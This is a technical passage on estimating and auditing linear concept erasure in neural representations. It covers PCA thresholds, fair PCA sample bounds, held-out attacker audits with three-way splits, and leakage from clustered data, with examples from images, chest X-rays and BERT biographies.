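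The average and the principal component can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose that N independent pairs give the differences

D_i = δ + ε_i

where the noise ε_i is normal with variance τ² in each of d coordinates. Two numbers determine the result: γ = d/N, the number of dimensions per pair, and ℓ = ‖δ‖²/τ², the strength of the concept relative to the noise in one coordinate.

By the same argument as for class averages, the squared cosine between the average of the differences and δ is about

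1 / (1 + γ/ℓ)

This falls smoothly as ℓ shrinks. The principal component is the leading eigenvector of the average of D_i D_iᵀ. For large d and N its squared cosine with δ approaches

(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ, and 0 otherwise

Below the threshold, the eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to the concept, and deleting it removes none of the signal.

The threshold exists because the eigenvector ignores which member of each pair is positive. Swapping the two members changes D_i to −D_i but leaves D_i D_iᵀ unchanged. The average uses those labels to cancel the noise, whereas the eigenvector has to find the concept as a direction of unusually large spread. Without a concept, every direction has the same spread in the population, τ². In a finite sample, though, the eigenvalues of the noise alone extend up to τ²(1 + √γ)². The concept produces an eigenvalue of

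τ²(1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ)

which stands out only if ℓ exceeds √γ.

With four pairs per dimension, γ is 0.25 and the noise eigenvalues reach 2.25τ². A concept with ℓ = 1 produces an eigenvalue of 2.5τ², just above the noise. A concept with ℓ = 0.5 is exactly at the threshold, and its eigenvalue merges with the noise eigenvalues. The table shows the consequences for erasure, assuming the two members of a pair are otherwise independent, which gives s² = 2ℓ.

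| At γ = 0.25 | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared cosine, average | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Squared cosine, eigenvector | 0 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best AUROC before erasure | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| After deleting the average | 0.658 | 0.673 | 0.686 |
| After deleting the eigenvector | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.706 |

Above the threshold, deleting the eigenvector leaves a squared residual 1 + 1/ℓ times as large as deleting the average does. The two residuals are nearly equal for a strong concept (large ℓ), but at ℓ = 1 deleting the eigenvector leaves twice the squared residual.

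To pass the threshold, a sample needs more than d/ℓ² pairs. In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 4,096 pairs for ℓ = 1 and 16,384 for ℓ = 0.5. Many studies use far fewer. With 250 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvector is uninformative unless ℓ is above 4.05, which for independent pair members means a separation of about 2.8. The average has no threshold, but at that strength it is still 64 degrees off. Matching the pairs closely helps both methods, because the subtraction cancels content that the two members share, which lowers τ².

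### Where the threshold comes from

The formula for paired differences is a special case of a theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. They add a fixed matrix of low rank to a large matrix of random noise and derive the limits of the leading singular values and vectors. Their first worked example is normal noise with a non-zero mean. If the difference vectors form the columns of a matrix, the concept contributes the same column δ to each, which is a matrix of rank one. Their limit for the squared cosine, with c = γ and θ² = ℓ, is

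1 − c(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + c))

and it simplifies to the formula above. Their threshold θ > c^(1/4) is the same as ℓ > √γ.

Most of the literature treats a slightly different problem, the spiked covariance model, where the signal is an extra direction of variance rather than a shift of the mean. *Sparse PCA* (2024) calls the threshold in this model the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition and credits key results to those three mathematicians and to Silverstein and Paul. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with 500 dimensions, 1,000 samples and a signal of strength 1.5. The formulas give a signal eigenvalue of 3.33, above the noise edge of 2.91, but a squared cosine of only 0.58. An average with the same γ and ℓ would have a squared cosine of 0.75.

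Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the same squared cosine for the spiked model with fairly elementary matrix algebra. He notes that statistical physicists had found the threshold earlier and called it "retarded learning". He also shows that, in a finite sample, the leading eigenvector can suddenly switch to a random direction when the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the signal's eigenvalue, rather than at a fixed value of d/N. Near the threshold, two samples of the same size can therefore give a useful eraser and a useless one, whereas the quality of an average varies much less.

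The eigenvector does best when the noise is equal in all directions. If the noise is uneven, it can be biased even with unlimited pairs. Suppose that δ has length 1 along one coordinate and that the differences have variance 1 there, but variance 4 along an irrelevant coordinate. The average squared differences along these coordinates are 2 and 4, so the leading eigenvector is the irrelevant coordinate and the eraser leaves the concept untouched. Classifier weights turn towards directions in which the data vary little and principal components towards directions in which they vary a lot, but the average of the differences turns towards neither.

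Subtracting the mean of the inputs can also remove the concept before the principal components are computed. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for controlling language models, offers two variants. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members and applies principal component analysis to the resulting vectors. These come in opposite pairs, so their mean is zero and the analysis above applies. The other applies principal component analysis directly to the differences within pairs. Standard routines first subtract the mean of their inputs, which here is the estimate of δ. A routine that does this leaves only the variation between pairs, so under the equal-noise model the leading eigenvector is random however strong the concept is. Randomly swapping the members of each pair beforehand avoids this, because the mean of the differences is then close to zero.

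### A guarantee for fair principal component analysis

An eraser can also keep principal components rather than remove them. Fair principal component analysis compresses data to k dimensions, preserving as much variance as possible while hiding which of two groups each example belongs to. In *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) proved the first guarantee in this area that relates the size of the fitting sample to the error in the population.

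Their method keeps the compressed data out of an "unfair subspace" U, which is spanned by the mean difference δ and the j leading eigenvectors of H, the difference between the two groups' average values of xxᵀ. The user chooses j. Removing δ gives linear guardedness, and removing the eigenvectors of H targets the largest differences in spread, which nonlinear attackers could use.

Let the columns of V be the k orthonormal directions kept, and let V* be the best choice for someone who knows the population. The definition of approximate fairness and optimality requires that, with probability at least 1 − q, both of these hold:

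tr(VᵀΣV) ≥ tr(V*ᵀΣV*) − ε_o

‖P_U V‖ ≤ ε_f

The first condition limits the loss of variance, which Lee and colleagues measure relative to the best fair solution because ordinary principal component analysis may keep variance that the fairness constraint excludes. In the second condition, P_U projects onto U, so the norm is the greatest length that a unit vector in the kept subspace can have after projection onto U. If V is exactly perpendicular to an estimate of U with the right dimension, the norm is at most the sine of the largest principal angle between the estimate and U.

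The tolerance ε_f limits the distance between the class means after compression to ε_f‖δ‖, but an attacker's AUROC also depends on the within-class spread. With ‖δ‖ = 2 and ε_f = 0.05, the means differ by at most 0.1. If the narrowest kept direction has a within-class standard deviation of 1, the separation r is at most 0.1 and the AUROC at most 0.528. If the standard deviation is 0.2, r is at most 0.5 and the AUROC at most 0.638.

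The estimator has two stages and reads the data in blocks, so that it never has to store the whole dataset:

1. It estimates U. Running averages give the mean difference. For the eigenvectors of H, a noisy power method starts with j random directions, multiplies them by the current block's estimate of H, makes the results orthonormal and repeats with the next block. The estimator then removes from the mean difference the part that already lies along those eigenvectors, and adds the remainder, scaled to unit length, to the subspace.
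2. It applies the power method again, now to the covariance of the data, and projects out the estimated U before and after each multiplication. The result is V.

Lee and colleagues chose the power method over the popular Oja's method because H can have negative eigenvalues. If its eigenvalues are −2, 1 and 4, the two largest differences in spread correspond to −2 and 4, but Oja's method would return the directions for 1 and 4.

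Their theorem gives a sufficient number of examples for each stage. Leaving out logarithms, constants and one smaller term, the number for the first stage is

(1/p_min) · [ (K·v/Δ³) · (d·j/q² + α/η²) + σ²/(g_min²·η²) ]

where p_min is a lower limit on the share of the rarer group. Δ is the eigengap of H, between the last eigenvector included and the first left out, with both eigenvalues taken in absolute value. K limits the size of the last eigenvalue included, v is the variance of xxᵀ within a group, and σ describes how far points lie from their group mean. The length of the part of δ outside the leading eigenvectors of H is either zero or at least g_min. If it is zero, the last term disappears. Otherwise α also grows as 1/g_min². Finally, η is the accuracy that the estimate of U must reach, which is the smallest of ε_f and two tolerances that the second stage needs.

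If everything else stays fixed, halving p_min doubles the number of examples required, because half as many come from the rarer group. Halving g_min quadruples the terms that contain it, because the same noise turns a vector of half the length about twice as far. Halving the eigengap multiplies the terms that depend on it by eight. A factor of four comes from the usual inverse relation between the gap and the angle, as in the Davis–Kahan theorem, and the remaining factor of two comes from the extra blocks that the power method requires when the eigenvalues are close.

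The number for the second stage doesn't depend on p_min, g_min or ε_f, but the first stage depends on ε_o, because an inaccurate estimate of U can also make the method discard the wrong variance. Lee and colleagues call this the "price" of pursuing fairness.

For an eraser that removes only the mean difference, the last term matters most, and it agrees with the average-case formula for binary concepts. If the noise has unit variance in each of d dimensions, σ² is proportional to d, and the term becomes d/(p_min‖δ‖²ε_f²) up to a constant. The earlier small-angle formula gives d/(p(1 − p)‖δ‖² sin²θ), and p(1 − p) is between p_min/2 and p_min.

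The growth as 1/g_min² comes from limiting the error in angle. When differences are weak, this requirement is stricter than a limit on the remaining signal. With a fixed limit on the remaining gap between the means, ε_f can be larger when ‖δ‖ is smaller, so ‖δ‖ cancels. The dependence on the eigengap also comes from the requirement on angles.

The theorem is too pessimistic for planning sample sizes. Lee and colleagues applied their method to photographs of celebrities with 38,804 pixels per colour channel, using five blocks of 32,000 images and j = 2. For a failure probability of 0.1, d·j/q² alone is 7.8 million, but the training set had only 162,770 images. The method still altered the sensitive attribute, eyeglasses, in photographs outside the training set, blurring sunglasses and drawing eyes in their place. Lee and colleagues show these images but do not measure how well an attacker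 could still detect glasses.

They report numbers for a census dataset with 102 features, which they compressed to two dimensions:

| Method | Variance kept | Distance between groups | Accuracy of predicting income | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary principal components | 6.9% | 0.374 | 82.4% | 0.19 |
| Mean difference removed | 5.7% | 0.002 | 80.6% | 0.07 |
| Also 15 eigenvectors of H | 4.1% | 0.001 | 75.5% | 0.00 |
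| INLP | 1.9% | 0.001 | 75.7% | 0.00 |

The distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is sensitive to differences in shape as well as in the mean. Removing one direction eliminated over 99% of it, but a nonlinear income classifier's positive prediction rates for the two groups still differed by 7 percentage points. Removing the 15 eigenvectors closed that gap but lowered accuracy by 5 points. INLP also closed the gap with similar accuracy, but it kept less than half as much variance.

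## Measuring the residual signal on held-out data

The residual separation r depends on the true difference δ, so nobody can compute it from the fitting sample. An auditor has to estimate it from other examples, usually by training an attacker on erased representations and recording its AUROC. The AUROC depends heavily on which examples the auditor uses to train the attacker and which to test it.

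### Attacks that reuse the fitting sample

A logistic attacker trained on the eraser's own sample keeps its weights at zero, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 even on new data. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because zero weights also minimise the penalty. Jin and colleagues got a test AUROC of exactly 0.500 this way on images of hands, but an attacker trained on other images could still detect the concept.

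Cross-validation inside the fitting sample has a different problem. Suppose an auditor fits the eraser on all n examples, divides the erased examples into five equal folds with the same class balance, trains an attacker on four folds and tests it on the fifth. The eraser makes the two class averages equal over all n examples, so if they differ by a vector g in the four training folds, they must differ by −4g in the test fold. The attacker learns g from the training folds and therefore ranks the two classes in the wrong order on the test fold.

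The size of the effect depends on the variance of the averages. In whitened units, the gap in the test fold has a length of about √(4d/m), where m is the effective count of the whole sample. For 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions, this length is 1.1, which gives an AUROC of about 0.22. An attacker who expected the reversal could flip the scores and reach 0.78. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore indicates overlapping samples, not thorough erasure. Jin and colleagues fix the orientation of each score before testing and never flip it afterwards. They warn that a value below 0.5 is a reversal, not chance performance.

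### Three groups of examples

The remedy is to divide the labelled examples into three groups, A, B and C. The auditor fits the eraser on A, applies it to B and C, then trains a fresh attacker on B and tests it on C. All examples from one person or video go into the same group.

C has to be separate from B because a high-dimensional attacker overfits its training data. With 2,000 balanced training examples in 1,024 dimensions, the class averages differ by about 1.4 whitened standard deviations from noise alone. Even after a perfect erasure, an attacker tested on its own training data would have an AUROC of about 0.84. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) makes the same point about training accuracy, which in very high dimensions can reach 100% for the real labels and for any random shuffling of them.

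He and colleagues divided people into five folds and used each fold in turn as C. They assigned 80% of the remaining people to A and 20% to B, and held back a tenth of each for choices such as when to stop training. They computed the AUROC within each fold and averaged the five values. Pooling the scores first would be a mistake because each fold has its own eraser and attacker, so scores from different folds have no common scale.

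The size of C determines how precisely the auditor can measure the AUROC. Near chance, with n balanced test examples, its standard error is about 1/√(3n). Jin and colleagues once planned to stop an iterative eraser when the 95% interval for the AUROC lay between 0.45 and 0.55 for three deletions in a row. With their 200 validation images, the interval is about ±0.08, so even a perfect eraser would almost never satisfy the rule. They acknowledge that the rule had essentially no power at this size. The rule needs more than 500 images, and 2,000 would narrow the interval to ±0.025.

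### A simulation with a known answer

Jin and colleagues tested the three-part split on the simulation described earlier, where the label is the sign of one of 1,024 coordinates and deleting one direction is enough. They drew 14,000 examples, with 10,000 as the pool for A and 2,000 each for B and C. For each size of A, they took a balanced sample from the pool, applied mean projection, trained a logistic attacker on B and tested it once on C. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

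The average AUROC was 0.881 with 100 examples in A, 0.754 with 1,000, 0.683 with 2,000, 0.622 with 4,000 and 0.572 with 8,000. An oracle eraser, which set the first coordinate to zero, had an AUROC of 0.499 at every size. All the leakage after mean projection therefore came from error in the estimated direction. A researcher who saw 0.881 on real data might well conclude that the concept occupies many directions, which would be false here.

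The attacker's own estimation error also shapes these numbers. The formula given earlier for an attacker with limited data describes this effect, and its derivation is short. In whitened coordinates, the true gap after erasure is a vector g of length r. The averages in B give the attacker an estimate g + ζ, where each coordinate of the noise ζ has variance 1/m_B and m_B is the effective count of B. (Earlier this count was m_A, for "attacker"; from here on the letter refers to the group.) Suppose that the attacker uses this estimate as its weights. The class means of the score then differ by g·(g + ζ), which averages r². The standard deviation of the score within a class is the length of g + ζ, about √(r² + d/m_B). Dividing one by the other gives

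separation achieved ≈ r² / √(r² + d/m_B)

In the simulation m_B is 500, so d/m_B is about 2.05. The simplest prediction assumes that each class has unit variance in every direction, which makes the original separation 1.60. The table compares this prediction with the measurements. It also lists the best AUROC any linear attacker could reach and a refined prediction, which is explained below.

| Examples in A | Best possible | Simple prediction | Refined prediction | Measured |
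|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.789 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.813 | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.747 | 0.622 | 0.617 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.687 | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.572 |

(The best possible values are exact for this label. If a score has correlation ρ with the first coordinate, its AUROC is ½ + (2/π)·arcsin(ρ/√2), and after erasure the largest available ρ is the sine of the angle between δ and δ̂ in the original coordinates.)

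The simple prediction is within 0.01 of the measurements at the three largest sizes. At 100 examples it is too low by 0.09.

### Why the simple prediction fails for small samples

The variance of the first coordinate within each class is 0.36, not 1 as the formula assumes. This has little effect after a good erasure, because most of the remaining gap lies along other coordinates. But an eraser fitted on 100 examples deletes an almost random direction and leaves the first coordinate nearly intact, so the attacker's score varies less within each class than the formula assumes. Correcting the variance raises the prediction at 100 examples from 0.789 to 0.836.

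The rest of the gap comes from the attacker's weights. Logistic regression gives extra weight to directions in which the classes vary little, so its weights differ from the plain difference between class averages. As long as its weights are small, it behaves like a discriminant classifier with weights (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ĝ, where Σ̂ is the covariance estimated from B and ĝ is the difference between B's class averages. Jin and colleagues set the penalty to C = 0.01. If C has its usual meaning in scikit-learn, λ is 4/(C·n) for n balanced attacker examples, or 0.2 here.

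Estimating the covariance has a price. For equal variances, *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* gives it as a factor on the separation:

√((1 + γλM²) / (1 + γM)), with M = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ)

where γ is the dimension divided by the number of training examples. With 2,000 examples γ is 0.51, and the factor is 0.84. Without any penalty it would be 0.70, and with an extremely strong penalty it would be 1.

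The simulated attacker has this disadvantage at every size of A. It also gives extra weight to the narrow direction in which the gap lies, 1.8 times as much when A has 100 examples but only 1.09 times as much when A has 8,000. The extra weight more than offsets the disadvantage at 100 examples but not at 8,000. With both effects included, the refined prediction is within 0.01 of every measurement, and no constant in it was fitted to the results.

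The measured signal therefore depends on the penalty. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recalls and confirms an earlier finding that, for two equally common normal classes with equal variance in every direction, an infinitely strong penalty gives the lowest test error at any sample size. In that limit the weights become the difference between the class averages. But the finding doesn't extend to every distribution, and in the simulation at 100 examples a moderate penalty does better. An auditor should tune the penalty within B, because an attacker with a poorly chosen penalty makes the eraser look better than it is.

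### What a better-supplied attacker could reach

A measured AUROC depends on the amount of data used to train the attacker as well as on the eraser. For the simulated eraser fitted on 8,000 examples, r is 0.69. Against this same eraser, an attacker who knows the within-class covariance reaches an AUROC of about 0.55 with 500 training examples, 0.58 with 2,000, 0.64 with 10,000 and 0.68 with 100,000, which is close to the limit of 0.69.

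When the attacker has little data, a larger A also seems more beneficial than it is. If d/m_B is much larger than r², the achieved separation is roughly r²·√(m_B/d), so it shrinks in proportion to r². When A grew from 4,000 to 8,000 examples, the measured advantage over chance fell by 41%, from 0.122 to 0.072, while the best possible advantage fell by only 24%.

Solving the formula for r partly corrects for this. If t is the separation that corresponds to the measured AUROC, then

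r² ≈ ½·(t² + t·√(t² + 4d/m_B))

The measured AUROC of 0.572 gives t = 0.26 and r = 0.63, so the estimated best AUROC is 0.67. This corrected value is still slightly below the true value of 0.69 because the formula assumes a better attacker than the one in the experiment.

An auditor can also estimate r without training an attacker. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) studies testing whether two normal distributions have the same mean by checking whether a classifier beats chance on held-out data. The power of this indirect test grows at the best possible rate, but it may be worse than a direct test by a constant factor. To estimate r directly after erasure, the auditor computes the difference between the class averages in B and in C, in whitened coordinates, and takes the dot product of the two differences. The noise in B is independent of the noise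 in C, so the expected value is r². In the simulation with 8,000 examples in A, the estimate would be about 0.48 with a standard error of 0.08, which puts the best AUROC between roughly 0.67 and 0.70. With the same examples, the trained attacker reached an AUROC of only 0.572. The direct method needs an accurate within-class covariance, and inverting a sample covariance from n examples inflates the result by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n).

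### Hand contact in photographs and video

Jin and colleagues ran the same three-part test on 1,024-dimensional features from V-JEPA2, a video model. One dataset, 100DOH, has photographs labelled by whether a hand is touching something. The other, TouchMoment, pairs clips from the same video, with the positive ending as a hand touches an object and the negative ending half a second earlier. Their eraser was LEACE with a covariance estimate shrunk towards equal variance in every direction. Shrinkage, like any other choice of covariance estimate, doesn't change which direction LEACE deletes.

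On 100DOH, the attacker's AUROC fell from 0.876 with 100 examples in A to 0.647 with 6,000. On TouchMoment, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. At the largest sizes, the standard deviation over five partitions of the videos was below 0.014.

Before erasure, linear attackers reached 0.885 and 0.944 on the two datasets, so erasers fitted on 100 examples had removed almost nothing. These values correspond to original separations of about 1.7 and 2.2, though the true separations are probably larger because those attackers were also trained on limited data. In another experiment with the same roles, B received about 30% of the training examples. If that share applies here, the formulas give the following:

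| Dataset | Examples in A | Predicted AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100DOH | 100 | 0.85 | 0.876 |
| 100DOH | 6,000 | 0.63 | 0.647 |
| TouchMoment | 100 | 0.91 | 0.927 |
| TouchMoment | 4,000 | 0.66 | 0.626 |

Sampling error alone would thus produce about as much leakage as we observe. TouchMoment does better than predicted at 4,000 examples, perhaps because its positives and negatives come in pairs from the same video, so whatever the two clips share cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

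Real features have no oracle, but the shape of the curve can help show whether sampling error explains the residual signal. Under the earlier formula, 1/r² ≈ 1/s² + m/(d − 1), 1/r² increases linearly with m, the effective count of A. In the simulation, after the correction above is applied to each measured AUROC, 1/r² rises by 0.0011 to 0.0012 per unit of m, close to the theoretical slope of 1/1,023, or about 0.0010. If 1/r² instead levels off as A grows, something other than sampling error is contributing to the residual signal.

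### Faces and chest tubes

The attacker's error matters even for the celebrity photographs that He and colleagues used, where A was far larger and the held-out linear attacker had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554. Correcting for this error gives a best AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 if the classes are balanced and 0.60 to 0.62 if only 5% of the photographs are positive. The attributes in the study fall between these two class balances, so a linear attacker with unlimited data might have nearly twice the measured advantage over chance.

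The chest radiographs are much harder to audit. Among patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 images in A and 25 in B show a chest tube, and the attacker reached 0.651 after He and colleagues erased the tube direction within each diagnosis. The attacker formula gives similar scores for an attacker with 25 positives, 0.63 if the original separation was 2 and 0.69 if it was 3. An attacker with ample data could reach 0.87 at an original separation of 2. An audit result of 0.65 is therefore compatible with an eraser that has failed almost completely, and a hospital that read it as mild leakage would be badly misled.

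### How far above 0.5 counts as leakage

An attacker that has learned nothing rarely scores exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. To measure how far its score can vary, He and colleagues shuffled the sensitive label in B, trained the attacker on the shuffled labels and tested it on the true ones. They repeated this and took the 97.5th percentile of the scores. Their margin was the distance between that percentile and 0.5, with a minimum of 0.02. It was 0.0233 for the photographs and 0.0785 for the radiographs, so an attack on the radiographs had to score above 0.578 to count.

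They shuffled the tube labels only among patients with the same diagnosis. This keeps the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, so the shuffled data differ from the real data only in what the images reveal about tubes beyond the diagnosis. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes the same method for comparing a classifier's performance between two groups. Shuffling group membership separately among positives and negatives gives an exact test, even if positives are more common in one group than the other.

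The margin for the radiographs is wide partly because each test fold has only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. For a score unrelated to the label, chance alone would give the combined AUROC in one fold a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.056 would be a typical margin for a single fold. The observed margin is larger. One possible reason is that an attacker trained on shuffled labels still computes some function of the image, and that function can happen to correlate with the presence of a tube. He and colleagues also used only 20 shuffles, so the 97.5th percentile depends on the one or two most extreme results.

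This kind of margin measures what the audit can detect, not how much leakage is acceptable. He et al. make this distinction when they use the margin to compare two erasers. With a margin of 0.0785, the audit would not detect leakage that gives an attacker an AUROC of 0.57.

Shuffling can also expose a faulty split. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) considers diagnostic models trained on many recordings per person. If one person's recordings are in both the training and the test data, a model can identify the person and predict the label attached to them in training, even if that label is random. If the analyst shuffles the labels before splitting the recordings, the AUROC under shuffled labels centres on a value other than 0.5. He and colleagues' procedure wouldn't reveal this because it shuffles only the attacker's training labels, but they prevent the problem by keeping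 each person in one group.

### Separating sampling error from other leakage

Two other kinds of leakage can raise a held-out AUROC, and a larger A removes neither.

Task-conditional leakage is information about the concept that remains among examples with the same value of some other label. Erasure can make this leakage unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove. In their radiographs, 88% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs is 1 higher, on average, in patients who have one. If tubes made no difference to the score within a diagnosis, patients with a tube would average 0.77 higher overall. Linear guardedness requires the overall averages to be equal, so if tubes shift the score equally in both diagnoses, they must lower it by 0.77. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can use that shift to help infer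 whether a patient has a tube, and fitting the eraser on a larger sample only enforces the shift more exactly.

The other kind is the nonlinear leakage described earlier, which comes from differences in spread or shape. Sampling error, task-conditional leakage and nonlinear leakage behave differently under three checks:

| Source of leakage | Attacker that detects it | Present on the fitting sample? | As A grows |
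|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Linear, trained on new data | No | Shrinks towards zero |
| Task-conditional | Linear, given the other label | Yes | Levels off |
| Nonlinear | Neural network | Yes | Levels off |

The radiographs from He and colleagues show all three. The next table compares erasers fitted on earlier patients with erasers fitted on the released images themselves. Fitting on the released images removes most of the sampling error, and a later section considers it as a remedy. In both cases, the attackers were trained on other patients and were given the diagnosis.

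| Attack within a diagnosis | Eraser fitted on other patients | Eraser fitted on the released images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, after LEACE, no collapsed lung | 0.608 | 0.564 |
| Linear, after LEACE, collapsed lung | 0.604 | 0.530 |
| Linear, after erasing within each diagnosis, no collapsed lung | 0.651 | 0.502 |
| Linear, after erasing within each diagnosis, collapsed lung | 0.594 | 0.483 |
| Neural network, after LEACE, both groups | 0.771 | 0.740 |

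Once the sampling error is removed, a linear attacker performs at chance after erasure within each diagnosis, so sampling error explains its earlier success against this method. After ordinary LEACE, the linear attacker still scores 0.564 and 0.530 because of task-conditional leakage. The neural network's score drops by only 0.03, so most of what it detects is nonlinear.

On the celebrity photographs, the task-conditional part is larger when the two labels are more strongly associated. For one image model, a linear attacker given the other attribute averaged 0.579 over all attribute pairs and 0.619 over the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

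*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for task-conditional leakage by training a separate linear attacker on each value of the task label. He et al. train one attacker and give it the label as an extra input, so the linear version must use the same direction for both values. Separate attackers can find a signal that points in different directions in the two groups, but each has fewer examples to learn from. On a dataset of biographies, most of the erasers in *Operational Abstractions* passed the ordinary linear test but still had high task-conditional leakage.

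An attacker trained on A is useful for measuring nonlinear leakage. The class means coincide on A, so a neural network trained there has no linear difference to learn, and whatever it can still predict in C must come from the shape of the data. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) use this design for text in *MANCE*. They fit each eraser and train the attackers on the same 7,200 examples, use 2,400 others only to decide when to stop training the attackers, and report results on another 2,400. After LEACE, a small neural network still beat the majority guess by about 19 percentage points, averaged over 39 combinations of language model and concept. When they also deleted the two directions in which the classes differed most in spread, about 9 points remained. This design would barely detect a linear residual caused by sampling error, so the 9 points don't measure how well the eraser's direction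 generalises.

### Which split fits which use

If an eraser will process data from people who weren't in the fitting sample, the audit needs all three groups, with different people in each. For speech, this means new speakers and not just new recordings, as the next section explains. B should be as large as the dataset a real attacker could collect. If that is impossible, the auditor can report m_B and the corrected r beside the AUROC. Many teams will refit the final eraser on all their data after the audit, which makes the audit slightly pessimistic. For a strong concept, refitting the celebrity eraser on all 161,840 photographs instead of 93,000 would reduce r by about a quarter.

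A different test is needed when an organisation erases a fixed collection once and then publishes it. The examples under attack are part of the fitting sample, so C should come from the published collection. If the attacker has separate data, B should come from outside the collection. If the attacker instead knows the labels of some published examples, B lies inside the collection too, and the auditor has to check for the reversed scores described at the start of this section.

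Researchers who erase a concept to see whether a trained model relies on it are testing a fixed reader, so they can measure the effect on its outputs in C without any B. But that effect doesn't show that the information is gone. Jin and colleagues took the 50 of the 1,024 TouchMoment feature coordinates that best predicted touch and replaced each with its average. A classifier trained before the change lost 0.052 more AUROC than when they replaced 50 random coordinates. For a classifier retrained after the change, the extra loss was 0.001.

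## Correlated examples and classes absent from the fitting sample

The sample-size formulas so far treat the fitting examples as independent, but real examples often come in groups. Frames from one recording share a voice and a microphone, X-rays of one patient share an anatomy, and tokens from one document share a topic. Averaging over a group doesn't remove what its members share, so the estimate of a class mean can be much less precise than it would be with the same number of independent examples.

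### Rows that share noise

The usual measure of this sharing is the intraclass correlation ρ, which Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, define as the proportion of the total variance that lies between groups. If n rows come in groups of b, the variance of their average exceeds that of n independent rows by a factor called the design effect:

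1 + (b − 1)ρ

*Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies this to a trial with 10 electrodes per patient and ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so 2,800 electrodes provide as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Adding more electrodes per patient soon adds little, because with G groups the effective number of rows cannot exceed G/ρ, which is five per patient here and one per patient if ρ is 1.

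For an eraser, suppose that every row in a group has the same label, as when the concept is gender and the groups are people. After whitening, each direction has its own intraclass correlation, and the residual adds up the noise over all of them. The strong-concept limit becomes

r² ≈ (1 + (b − 1)ρ̄) · (d − 1)/m

where ρ̄ is the average of ρ over the whitened directions. A design effect of 2.8 multiplies r by 1.67. It also raises the number of balanced examples needed for a best AUROC of 0.55 in 768 dimensions from 97,000 to 272,000.

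If every group has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the noise shared within each group cancels, as in the TouchMoment pairs. The factor is then 1 − ρ̄, so grouping reduces the estimation error.

The celebrity dataset has about 20 photographs per person, and a small correlation between photographs of the same person is enough to bring the predicted AUROC of a trained attacker into the measured range. For a balanced attribute that never changes within a person, a ρ̄ of 0.1, which is a guess, would raise the prediction from 0.523 to 0.539.

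Resampling whole clusters of examples avoids the need to guess ρ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples clusters of test questions rather than single questions, because several questions may concern the same passage. Someone fitting an eraser can likewise resample speakers or patients and measure how much the estimated direction changes.

### Images or patients

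When examples are grouped, one must also decide which means the eraser should equalise. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fitted LEACE on 44,622 chest X-rays from 15,000 patients to remove sex, race and age. They then trained linear classifiers on one average embedding per patient. With the image model RAD-DINO, the AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, still well above the chance level of 0.5. Ordinary sampling error is unlikely to explain the remaining signal, because the fitting sample contained every patient in the test.

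Askari and Golnari suggest the mismatch between images and patients as one possible reason. A class mean over images counts a patient with ten X-rays ten times, while a mean over patients counts each patient once. If patients with many X-rays differ from those with few, equal class means over images can leave unequal means over patients, and adding more patients wouldn't fix that. Averaging each patient's images also cancels some of the noise, so any remaining gap is larger when measured in standard deviations.

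### Biographies before and after fine-tuning

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) test most directly how erasers generalise, using the three-part split in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. For text, they used BERT to encode short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They repeated the experiment on BERT models fine-tuned to predict the profession. The table gives the accuracy of linear attackers.

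| | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, before erasure | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| Gender, after LEACE | 58.6% | 68.5% |
| Gender, always guessing the majority | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Profession, before erasure | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Profession, after LEACE | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| Profession, always guessing the majority | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Naowarat and colleagues call the leakage on the pretrained model near-optimal. Deleting the weights of a logistic classifier instead left gender accuracy at 98.7%, as expected from the bias described earlier.

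The 30.0% accuracy for profession is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, because accuracy can stay at the majority rate while some signal remains. For example, if r is 0.3 between the most common profession and one a third as common, the attacker should guess the rarer profession only when a biography scores more than about 3.7 standard deviations beyond the midpoint.

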